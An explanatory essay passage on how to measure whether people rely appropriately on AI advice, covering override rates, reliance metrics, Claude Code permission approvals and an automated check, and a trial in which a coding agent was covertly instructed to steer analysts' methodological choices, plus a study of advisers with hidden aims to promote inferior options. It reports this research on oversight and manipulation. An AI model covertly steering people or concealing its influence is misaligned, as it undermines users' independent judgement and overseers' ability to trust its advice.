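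Officers also influence the score when they fill in the questionnaire. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that almost every question requires some judgement, for example about whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated. An officer worried about a woman may give answers that produce a high level, and then has no reason to change it.

The 95 percent figure is old. In 2019 the ministry added a second scale for the risk of homicide, which automatically raises some low scores to medium or high. Alert officers would previously have raised these scores by hand, so a fall in overrides after 2019 does not necessarily mean that officers became less alert. VioGén-2 replaced the system in October 2024, and a new police protocol has applied since July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory.

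### Permission requests from coding agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026 the company put the figure at 97 percent, which means rejections had fallen from 7 percent to 3 percent. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The most cautious users may also have changed their settings so that they saw fewer requests.

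Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, while acknowledging that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone doesn't show whether users are checking what they approve. If 1 percent of requests are dangerous, a user who rejects 3 percent could be catching all of them.

Much better evidence comes from an experiment in which the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. Partway through, the company changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers who saw it early in a session rejected it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

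Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and people usually take more care when they are being watched.

Claude Code users are much more likely to refuse when the agent shows them a plan for a whole task, and they reject 39 percent of these plans. They may read plans more closely because plans appear less often and affect more of the work. But a user may also reject a sound plan because she has thought of a feature she would rather have, whereas her preferences rarely matter when the request is to run a routine test. The difference between 3 and 39 percent therefore doesn't show that users catch thirteen times as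 many mistakes in plans.

### Finding out whether overrides help

To judge whether overrides help, an office needs to know q, the share of overridden recommendations that were wrong. Staff usually can't work this out from results alone, because they often can't see what would have happened without the override. If a police officer raises a woman's risk level and nobody attacks her, the extra protection may have worked or the officer may have been wrong. An employer that rejects a recommended applicant never finds out how well she would have done the job.

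Comparing people who override at different rates can reveal part of the answer. Suppose a court assigns similar defendants at random to two judges, and a tool recommends release for 1,000 of each judge's defendants. The first judge releases all 1,000, and 100 fail to return for trial. The second overrides the tool and keeps 100 in jail, and 80 of the 900 she releases fail to return.

Her full group would probably have had about 100 failures too, so roughly 20 of the 100 people she jailed would have failed to return. That is twice the average rate, which means she can identify riskier defendants than the tool can. If 90 of her 900 had failed to return, the people she jailed would have been no riskier than the rest, and her overrides would have been no better than random.

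Even the better result doesn't show that she should have overridden the tool. She jailed about 80 people who would have come back, and whether preventing 20 missed trials justifies that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The calculation also fails if the judges differ in other ways that affect whether defendants return, such as one of them sending reminders.

Anthropic's experiment allows a simpler comparison because the company knew which commands were dangerous. Its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 143. The check caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught 6 that the check had missed. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

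A specialist reviewing her own company's systems might add far more than these testers did, and Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. But the result is a reason not to assume that a human veto will improve a good automated check just because the human is independent of it.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

Treating any override rate below 5 percent as rubber-stamping is unreliable because it doesn't account for how often the tool is wrong. If a tool is wrong in 1 percent of cases and its reviewers catch every mistake without rejecting any good advice, their override rate is 1 percent, and they would be wrongly classed as rubber-stamping. Reviewers of a tool that is wrong in 30 percent of cases would pass with an override rate of 6 percent, although they must be missing at least 80 percent of its mistakes.

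Anthropic's automated check would probably fail the rule too. Anthropic reports that an earlier version, tested on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work, so the overall block rate was presumably far below 5 percent. Yet the version in the experiment stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the people stopped 13.6 percent.

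A threshold based on the tool's error rate is more defensible. If experts have found that about 10 percent of recommendations are wrong, and the office wants staff to catch at least half of these, an override rate below 5 percent means that staff are catching too few. A rate above 5 percent doesn't prove that they are catching enough, since Office B could reach it while catching only a handful of mistakes. The office would also have to recalculate the threshold whenever the developer updated the tool.

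Turning the override rate into a target would make matters worse. Suppose a manager tells both benefits offices to override 8 percent of recommendations instead of 4. If Office B's staff choose the additional 40 claims as badly as they chose the first 40, they correct 4 mistakes and create 36, so their correct decisions fall from 868 to 836.

Office A also does worse. Its staff have already overridden the recommendations they thought were wrong, so they may have to choose the next 40 almost at random. Only 62 of the remaining 960 recommendations are wrong, so they would correct about 3 mistakes and create about 37. Their number of correct decisions would fall from 936 to about 901, barely better than following the AI every time.

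Sensible employees would look for less harmful ways to meet the target. They could override recommendations in low-stakes cases, or change a sentence in each draft if edits count. A programmer could reject a harmless command and approve it when the agent asks again. Her manager could raise the override rate by approving the easiest cases automatically, which removes them from the denominator. In Colorado, an employer that can use past departures from a score as evidence of independence would have another reason to produce a few.

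## Measuring whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice

Researchers measure how advice affects decisions by having people decide each case twice. For example, a caseworker reads a file and records a first verdict, then sees the AI's recommendation and records a final one. Comparing the two verdicts shows whether her decision changed after she saw the advice, and comparing both with the correct answer shows whether the change was an improvement.

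Psychologists developed this procedure to study advice between people. It needs more preparation than counting overrides, because someone has to collect the first verdicts and work out the correct answers.

### How far people move towards the advice

When the decision is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|.

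Suppose a caseworker estimates that a claimant earns $2,000 a month, the tool suggests $2,400, and she settles on $2,300. She has moved $300 of the $400 between her estimate and the tool's, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the tool's.

The vertical bars remove minus signs, so the formula also gives 0.75 if she moves $300 in the opposite direction, to $1,700. It gives no result if her first estimate was already $2,400. No single weight is always right. Averaging the two estimates is best if she and the tool are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, but a much more accurate tool should get more than half the weight.

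For yes-or-no decisions, the weight is 1 if she switches to the AI's answer and 0 if she doesn't. Averaging it over all the cases where she first disagreed gives the switch fraction, which is the same as the reliance level that Guo and colleagues define:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement.

If staff override the AI only on claims where they first disagreed with it, both benefits offices have a switch fraction of 200/240, or 83 percent, even though Office A's switches are much better chosen.

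### Separating good switches from bad ones

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, divide the disagreements according to who was right. They then calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct verdicts kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

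Of the 240 disputed claims, the AI is right about 170 and the staff about 70.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 200/240 = 83% | 200/240 = 83% |
| Relative AI reliance | 168/170 = 99% | 134/170 = 79% |
| Relative self-reliance | 38/70 = 54% | 4/70 = 6% |

Neither rate means much without the other. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 percent on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Someone who switched at random on 83 percent of disputed claims would score about 83 and 17. Office A scores higher than that on both rates, and Office B scores lower on both.

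The comparison with random switching also helps interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person read 16 reviews, gave a verdict on each, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their own. About half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI most. The AI was normally right 86 percent of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time, which gave them more bad advice to study.

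| | AI's verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 30% | 39% |
| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 69% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People without the highlighting kept a correct verdict against wrong advice 72 percent of the time, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But these people switched to wrong advice 28 percent of the time and to correct advice only 30 percent of the time, so they were reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong. People with the highlighting switched to correct advice 39 percent of the time and to wrong advice 31 percent of the time, so they showed some ability to tell the two apart. The improvement in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant.

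Reluctance to follow the AI lowered these participants' accuracy only a little, because the AI did no better than chance on the reviews they saw. It would lower accuracy much more in the benefits office. If staff there had the same two rates as the people who saw only the verdict, they would get about 831 of the 1,000 claims right, or about 845 with the rates from the highlighted version. They would get 900 right if they followed the AI every time. Staff might well follow a better tool more often, but the calculation shows why a pair of rates from one experiment can't rank people or interfaces in another setting.

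Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate overall only if it leads to complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Neither group in the experiment passed this test. Office A passes with 936 correct decisions, and Office B fails with 868.

### Eight patterns

If the first verdict, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible combinations. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, call them reliance patterns and build a whole family of measures by counting them. The two offices produce these counts:

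| First verdict | AI's advice | Final decision | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 730 | 730 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 168 | 134 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 38 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 32 | 66 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 30 |

The rows with zeros describe someone who agrees with the AI at first and then decides against it. That is rare but possible, for example if the AI explains a correct answer so poorly that the person begins to doubt it.

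The last row matters for measuring over-reliance. Many researchers count every wrong recommendation that a person accepts, which gives 62 out of 100 for Office A and 96 out of 100 for Office B. But staff in either office would have got 30 of those claims wrong by themselves. The AI's advice led Office A's staff to abandon a correct verdict only 32 times. The other 30 count as over-reliance if the purpose is to measure how many of the tool's mistakes staff accept, but not if it is to measure the harm the tool caused by changing their minds.

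The names for these patterns can mislead. Campagner and colleagues call a switch from a wrong verdict to correct advice "beneficial over-reliance", although most other researchers would call it appropriate reliance. Comparing which rows of the table each study counted is safer than comparing the terms they use.

### The influence of AI on clinicians

Campagner and colleagues want to measure influence, meaning the AI's capacity to change a person's mind. Their influence index is the agreement between people's final decisions and the AI minus the agreement between their first decisions and the AI. In simple percentages, agreement rises from 76 to 96 percent in both offices, an increase of 20 points.

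They also measure the direction of the changes by subtracting changes for the worse from changes for the better and dividing by all changes. Office A scores (168 − 32)/200 = 0.68 and Office B scores (134 − 66)/200 = 0.34. Both scores are positive, so even in Office B the AI changes staff members' minds for the better more often than for the worse.

They applied the measures to studies of 330 clinicians who made more than 15,000 decisions about MRI scans, X-rays, heart recordings and endoscopies. Final decisions matched the AI's advice up to 81 percent of the time, but the influence index peaked at 0.27, for X-rays. Much of the agreement therefore seems to have existed before the clinicians saw the advice.

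For MRI scans, the main problem was clinicians sticking to wrong diagnoses. Campagner and colleagues compare the odds of keeping a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice with the odds of switching to the correct one. A ratio of 1 means the two were equally common, and the ratio for MRI scans was 6.94. Office A would score about 0.01 on this measure and Office B about 0.24, because their staff usually switch to the advised answer.

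*Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, pools six diagnostic studies with more than 300 medical professionals. When the AI contradicted them, they changed their diagnosis 28 percent of the time. The rate was 13 percent for knee MRI scans and 44 percent for spinal X-rays, but the X-ray figure comes from only seven specialists who read 12 images each.

Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance. It is the share of all cases that are good switches, correct refusals, rare cases where someone rejects a wrong answer that they and the AI had shared, or cases of agreement where the person's confidence moved in the right direction. The pooled score was 28 percent. They suggest treating a score below 30 percent as poor and one below 20 percent as a reason for corrective measures.

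These thresholds are hard to defend because the score depends heavily on how often people disagree with the AI. If no one's confidence changed, Office A would score 21 percent. Even staff who handled all 240 disputed claims perfectly would score only 24 percent, which counts as poor. They could raise their score by becoming more confident whenever the AI agreed with a correct verdict, but anyone who was already certain could not.

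### What asking for a first verdict changes

All these measures assume that the first verdict shows what the person would have decided without the AI, and that asking for it doesn't affect what happens next, but either assumption can be wrong.

People who have already committed to an answer may defend it against an AI's advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) raise this risk in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, and point out that in many real decisions people make no independent judgment before seeing the advice. In Cabitza and colleagues' studies, clinicians always gave a diagnosis first. They were reluctant to change it, so the researchers concluded that ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Some of that reluctance may have come from having to give a diagnosis first, and a radiologist who sees the AI's reading together with the scan might defer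 to it much more often.

Repeated use of an AI tool can also shift the judgments people make before they see its advice on the next case. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) noticed this in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, in which 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The participants used one AI model trained on balanced data and another trained on data with too many dengue cases.

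A tool that taught people to reach its conclusions on their own could therefore appear to lose influence. Suppose that after a year, benefits office staff have come to agree with the AI on 150 of the 240 claims they used to dispute. If they still override it on 40 of the remaining 90, the switch fraction falls from 83 to 56 percent, although the AI now shapes more of their decisions.

Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the first verdict already matches the advice, such as 760 of the 1,000 claims in each office, from their two rates because these cases provide almost no information about reliance. Each rate is therefore based on few cases. A caseworker who handles 100 claims will typically have only seven where her first verdict was right and the AI was wrong. If she keeps four of those verdicts, she scores 57 percent, and if she keeps three, she scores 43 percent.

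The measures also rely on hindsight, so staff can score poorly for missing mistakes that nothing in the file revealed. If the files gave no sign of the AI's mistakes in any of the 240 disputed claims, staff would do best to follow the AI every time, since it is right about 71 percent of them. Their relative self-reliance would then be zero, and their manager might conclude that they needed training.

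Schemmer and colleagues accept that perfect scores on both rates are a theoretical goal, because people can't detect random errors. Judging a real score requires knowing how high it could have been.

### A benchmark with the same information

Guo and colleagues calculate that upper limit. They compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first verdict and the AI's recommendation. She knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case, but not the correct answer to this one. When the person and the AI disagree, she picks the answer that is more likely to lead to a good result.

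Suppose that in 60 of the 240 disputed files, the claimant sent another document after the AI made its recommendation. Staff are right in 57 of these files and the AI in 3. In the other 180, the AI is right in 167 and staff in 13, and nothing in the files distinguishes those 13 from the other 167.

The rational decision-maker sides with the staff on the 60 files with late documents and with the AI on the rest. She gets 57 + 167 = 224 of the disputed claims right, plus the 730 that both the staff and the AI get right, for a total of 954. Although no one with the same information could expect to do better overall, her relative self-reliance is only 57/70, or 81 percent.

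Guo and colleagues compare this benchmark with a baseline, which is the better result of always following the AI or always following the person. Here the baseline is 900. The difference of 54 claims is the most that combining the two sources can add.

The rational decision-maker follows the AI on 180 of the 240 disputed claims, or 75 percent. Staff in each office follow it on 200, or 83 percent, so by this definition both offices over-rely on the AI by the same amount.

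To measure the loss from this, they calculate the best result someone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the staff do. With only 40 overrides, the rational decision-maker would use them all on files with late documents, correcting about 38 mistakes and creating 2.

| | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always follow the AI | 900 |
| Rational benchmark | 954 |
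| Best result with 40 overrides | 936 |
| Office A | 936 |
| Office B | 868 |

They can now divide each office's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − best result at the person's rate of following) ÷ (rational benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best result at the person's rate of following − actual result) ÷ (rational benchmark − baseline).

Reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, is 18/54, or 0.33, in both offices. Discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases, is zero in Office A and 68/54, or 1.26, in Office B.

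Office A's staff choose their overrides as well as anyone could, but they would do better if they also acted on the other 20 late documents. Telling Office B's staff to trust the AI less would help little, because they don't know which recommendations to distrust. Reminding them to look for late documents would help more.

Guo and colleagues measure these losses by their effect on results, so mistakes with small effects don't look large. Suppose staff and the AI disagree on 100 claims, and the staff are right about 51 of them and the AI about the other 49. If nothing else distinguishes the claims, following the AI on all 100 is extreme over-reliance, but it produces only two fewer correct decisions than following the staff. An office can also give a wrongly refused claim more weight than a wrongly approved one, which a simple count of correct answers doesn't allow.

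Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance leaves out the rejection of bad advice. The rate of following alone does leave it out, since the rate is the same for both offices. But the full method accounts for it, because a person who accepts the wrong recommendations loses points through discrimination loss.

A more serious limitation is that the rational decision-maker can only choose between the person's answer and the AI's. This works for approving or refusing a claim, but not as well for estimating an income, where the best answer may lie between the two, or for a draft ruling that a referee partly rewrites.

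### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three earlier experiments. In each one, it changed the explanation of why people had done badly.

In the first experiment, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had people look for fake hotel reviews with various kinds of AI help. People did best when they saw the AI's verdict together with its accuracy, but they still did worse than the AI alone. The reanalysis found that even the rational decision-maker would hardly have improved on the AI, because people's own verdicts added little to the AI's. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to testing whether explanations or training could produce a team much better than the AI, since neither could have done so here.

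The reanalysis also compared showing people the AI's accuracy with shading the words that influenced its verdict. Losses from following the AI too often or too rarely were similar under both displays, but people who saw the accuracy were better at telling when to follow it. A simple acceptance rate would not have shown this difference.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues made the second experiment fairer by choosing an AI about as accurate as the participants. In the part that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people answered multiple-choice questions from an American law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers didn't improve results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people follow the AI too readily, because the explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong.

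The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this accounted for only a small part of their loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. If they had followed the AI just as often, but on the right questions, they would have scored almost as well as the rational decision-maker. The human-AI teams had outperformed both people and the AI working alone, but captured only a small share of the possible gain.

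General warnings about over-reliance would therefore recover, at best, the small part of the loss. Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that help people see where the AI is likely to fail, whereas many current methods only describe how it reached its answer.

In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction with the question, while others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing it. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. According to the main text of the reanalysis, people who answered first followed the AI at closer to the best rate but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. An appendix to the same paper reverses the description of which group came closer to the best rate, so the result is weak evidence for asking people to decide first.

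The benchmark is also hard to estimate. Hotel reviews and exam questions are nearly all unique, so there are no repeated cases from which to learn how often the AI is right about each kind. In their main results, Guo and colleagues treat the experiment's data as the full population of cases. Where every case is unique, their rational decision-maker then effectively knows the answers, which brings back the hindsight that the method was meant to remove. In the benefits offices, this decision-maker would get 970 claims right instead of 954, failing only on the 30 where both the staff and the AI are wrong.

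The researchers acknowledge this and call the result an upper bound. They also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. The finding that people mostly fail to tell cases apart is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for how much they lose as a result.

### Accuracy can rise without better judgement

Schoeffer and colleagues show how easily an experiment can mistake more obedience for better judgement. Let a be the AI's accuracy and f the share of recommendations that people follow. If people can't tell right advice from wrong, then on average

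accuracy of final decisions = f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − a).

If an AI is right 70 percent of the time, people who follow a random 70 percent of its advice will be right 58 percent of the time. If a new interface persuades them to follow 90 percent of it, still at random, their accuracy rises to 66 percent. In a study that reported only accuracy, the interface would appear to have produced an eight-point improvement, although people were no better at spotting mistakes and the AI alone would have been right 70 percent of the time.

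The formula holds for any AI that is right more than half the time. So when an explanation, training course or warning seems to improve decisions and also leads to the AI being followed more often, researchers need to check whether people simply accepted more advice, both good and bad.

Schoeffer and colleagues do this by comparing people's accuracy with the best and worst accuracy possible at the rate they followed advice. Both benefits offices follow 96 percent of the AI's advice. An office would be right 94 percent of the time if all 40 of its overrides were correct, and 86 percent of the time if all 40 were mistaken. Office A's accuracy of 93.6 percent is 0.95 of the way up that range, while Office B's 86.8 percent is only 0.10 of the way up.

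Office B looks no better than chance by this measure, which compares its overrides with random picks from all 1,000 claims. It looks worse than chance by Schemmer and colleagues' two rates, which use only the 240 claims that staff disputed. Even random picks from those claims benefit from the staff's first verdicts, so chance is harder to beat.

The same reasoning limits how often a reviewer can override an AI and still improve on its accuracy. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, only 10 percent of its recommendations need correcting. A reviewer who overrides more than 20 percent of them is wrong more than half the times she does so, and will do worse than the AI alone.

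This approach needs no first verdicts, so an office could apply it to ordinary records once it knew the correct answers. But it can't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Staff who agreed with every recommendation before seeing it would get the same score as staff who gave up their own view each time.

### What studies measure now

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance. Most studies used several measures, and the most common was still plain accuracy.

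| Measure | Studies using it, out of 22 | Needs a first verdict? | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 | No | Yes |
| Over-reliance | 13 | Depends on the definition | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Under-reliance | 8 | Depends on the definition | Yes |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 | No | No |
| Switch fraction | 8 | Yes | No |
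| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Only two measures in the table, agreement with the AI and the switch fraction, can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, and neither shows whether people followed the right advice. Only one of the studies used weight of advice, probably because most of them had people choose among a few fixed options.

The review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so research on AI advice as a whole probably uses these simpler measures more than the table suggests. Schemmer and colleagues' two rates are recent, but their use has spread quickly. Researchers also study over-reliance more than under-reliance. Looking only for over-reliance would have missed under-reliance, the main problem in the MRI studies.

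Twenty of the 22 studies had people decide in two or more steps, usually giving an answer before they saw the advice. Twenty used people without relevant expertise, often recruited online. Seven simulated the AI. The tasks included identifying birds, solving mazes and planning trips, and nearly all had a fixed right answer. Few studies followed people long enough to show how their reliance changed with experience.

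These choices make experiments affordable and their scores easy to calculate, but the scores may not apply to a caseworker with ten years' experience and forty files to finish by evening. She knows more than an online participant and has much more to lose from a mistake, but she may have less time for each case.

### What a workplace would need

An office can hide the AI's recommendation on a random sample of claims until the caseworker has recorded a first verdict. Comparing the final decisions on those claims with those on other claims would show whether deciding first changes how often caseworkers follow the AI.

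The correct answers are harder to get. For Schemmer and colleagues' two rates, an expert panel has to examine only the disputed claims, 240 files instead of 1,000. The panel shouldn't know which verdict came from the AI, because its members' opinions of the tool could affect the scores.

Even a good panel's mistakes can distort the results. Suppose the panel gets 5 percent of Office A's disputed claims wrong. It will wrongly credit the staff with being right on 8 or 9 of the 170 claims where the AI was right. Since staff switched to the AI's verdict on nearly all of those, they will appear to have abandoned more correct verdicts than they did. Their measured relative self-reliance falls from 54 to about 48 percent.

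The panel also needs the same evidence that staff had when they decided. If it sees a payslip that arrived a month later, it may blame a caseworker for missing something that wasn't in the file. Guo and colleagues' benchmark requires even more information, because the office must know how often staff and the AI are right in each kind of case. An update to the tool can make those figures out of date.

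For some decisions, such as which of two good applicants to hire, experts may never agree on a correct answer. An office can still calculate the switch fraction for these decisions to learn how often the AI's advice prevails, but it can't tell from this whether people were right to follow the advice.

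## Testing whether the recommendation settles the outcome

A caseworker and an AI tool that read the same file will often agree because both rely on the same evidence. Asking the caseworker for her decision before she sees the tool's recommendation can show whether it changed her mind, but committing to an answer may make her less willing to change it than usual.

An experimenter can rule out shared evidence as the explanation by choosing the advice at random. If a coin flip determines whether the tool recommends option A or option B, the recommendation is unrelated to the evidence in the file. If people who are told "A" then choose A more often than people who are told "B", the difference is due to either the advice or chance.

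### The flip rate

The difference between those two groups is the flip rate:

flip rate = P(choose A | AI favours A) − P(choose A | AI favours B).

A flip rate of 0 means the advice made no difference on average, and a rate of 1 means it settled every decision. A negative rate means people tended to do the opposite of what the AI recommended.

Suppose 200 caseworkers each consider a claim that could reasonably go either way. The tool recommends approval to 100 of them and refusal to the other 100. In the first group 95 approve the claim, while in the second 23 approve it and 77 refuse. The flip rate is therefore 0.95 − 0.23 = 0.72. The follow rate, the share who decide as the tool recommended, is (95 + 77)/200 = 0.86.

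When half the people hear each recommendation, either number gives the other. The follow rate is the average of P(choose A | AI favours A) and P(choose B | AI favours B), and the second of these equals 1 − P(choose A | AI favours B). Therefore

follow rate = (1 + flip rate) ÷ 2, and flip rate = 2 × follow rate − 1.

People who completely ignored advice chosen by coin toss would still match it half the time, so a follow rate of 50 percent corresponds to a flip rate of zero.

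If nobody opposes the tool out of contrariness, a flip rate of 0.72 means that 72 decisions in 100 go whichever way the tool recommends. The other 28 would come out the same under either recommendation. In about 14 of those, the coin happens to select the recommendation that matches the decision, so about 86 decisions in 100 match the recommendation.

The shortcut doesn't work on ordinary records. If a tool recommends approving 90 percent of claims and the staff approve every claim without looking at the recommendations, the follow rate is 90 percent. The formula would give a flip rate of 0.8, but the true rate is zero.

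### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026) reports a trial that used this method. Fifty people with experience in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect, were each asked to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative with the programming agent Claude Code.

The cooperative offers its members an advisory service, and about 40 percent have signed up. The board wants to expand the service if it raises farms' productivity by roughly 3 to 4 percent and to end it otherwise, but hasn't said how to measure productivity, so the analysts had to decide that and three other questions of method. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), which gives a detailed account of the trial despite its sensational headline, reports that each choice could move the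 estimate by several percentage points.

Each choice had two defensible options. For each analyst, a virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour in each choice, and a fifth flip decided which final recommendation to the board it would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to bring up its favoured option when the analysis reached that choice and to make the strongest case the data supported. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

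| Choice | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or larger producers more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service, or all members | 81% |

Across the four choices, analysts followed the agent 86 percent of the time. The flip rate was 72 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 83. Even at the low end of that interval, the coin flip settled most of the choices.

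In 38 of the 200 choices, the analyst stated a preference before the agent did. When the agent then argued for the other option, analysts switched 60 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent when it agreed with them. The 6 percent figure is useful because people sometimes change their minds without prompting, and an ordinary switch fraction can't separate those changes from the ones the advice caused.

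There are few cases, but people presumably state a view first when they feel fairly sure of it, so the agent was probably overturning some of their firmer views. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before turning to the agent. The agent wrote the code, disagreed with two of the plan's main choices and explained why. The analyst told it to go ahead with its own recommendation.

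The agent gave its view first in 77 percent of the choices, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. In those cases, the analyst had not yet stated a position for the agent to overturn. In 39 percent of the choices, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

### A weaker effect at the last step

The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation to the board. When it favoured expanding the service, 54 percent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it was opposed. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100. The result is compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of roughly 35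 points.

They also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. Its preference raised the rate of such recommendations by 23 percentage points, but with a p-value of 0.11, this increase could easily be due to chance too.

The researchers think analysts had little left to decide by this stage, because their estimate was usually either above the board's threshold or below it. But the agent had already helped determine that estimate. The researchers could predict 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the service from the agent's four assigned preferences on method alone, compared with 61 percent by always guessing the more common recommendation.

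This last analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the flip rate. The direction of any causation is in little doubt, though, because nothing about the analysts or the farms could have affected the coin flips. Someone who tested only the final step would have found a small and uncertain effect, and might have concluded that the analysts were deciding for themselves.

### What the analysts reported

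Afterwards the analysts explained each choice in writing, without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. Seventy-seven percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments in their explanations, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

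Analysts who sided with the agent on all four choices were also about as confident as those who departed from it at least once. The two groups averaged 71 and 73, respectively, on a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation).

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That seems right, although the answers don't show that the analysts were deceiving themselves. The questionnaire asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and a person who finds an argument convincing can reasonably repeat it without saying where it came from. The question about ownership was about the final recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was weakest.

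The trial also doesn't distinguish persuasion from deference, because the agent always gave its reasons together with its preference. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". A third group, given the preference without any reasons, would help separate the two. If these analysts followed the preference nearly as often as those who were given reasons, the reasons had little effect on their decisions.

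### How far the result extends

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Registering a plan beforehand stops researchers from choosing a method that makes their results look better, and registering late weakens that protection. The delay matters little for the 72-point effect, which would appear under almost any reasonable method, but it matters more for the borderline result on the final recommendation.

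The trial also used a single invented task. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and their answers affected no real farm. An agricultural economist might have strong opinions about yield per hectare and be much harder to influence. Just under a third of the analysts had at most two years of professional analysis experience. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect, but a trial with 50 people could be too small to detect a moderate difference between novices and veterans.

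Agents aren't normally told to take sides. When the researchers ran the agent without that instruction, it still chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. It therefore favors certain options without being told to, although it might argue for them less persistently.

Since every option was defensible, the trial doesn't show that experts would accept a bad one. An experiment published in September 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* comes closer to testing that. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option.

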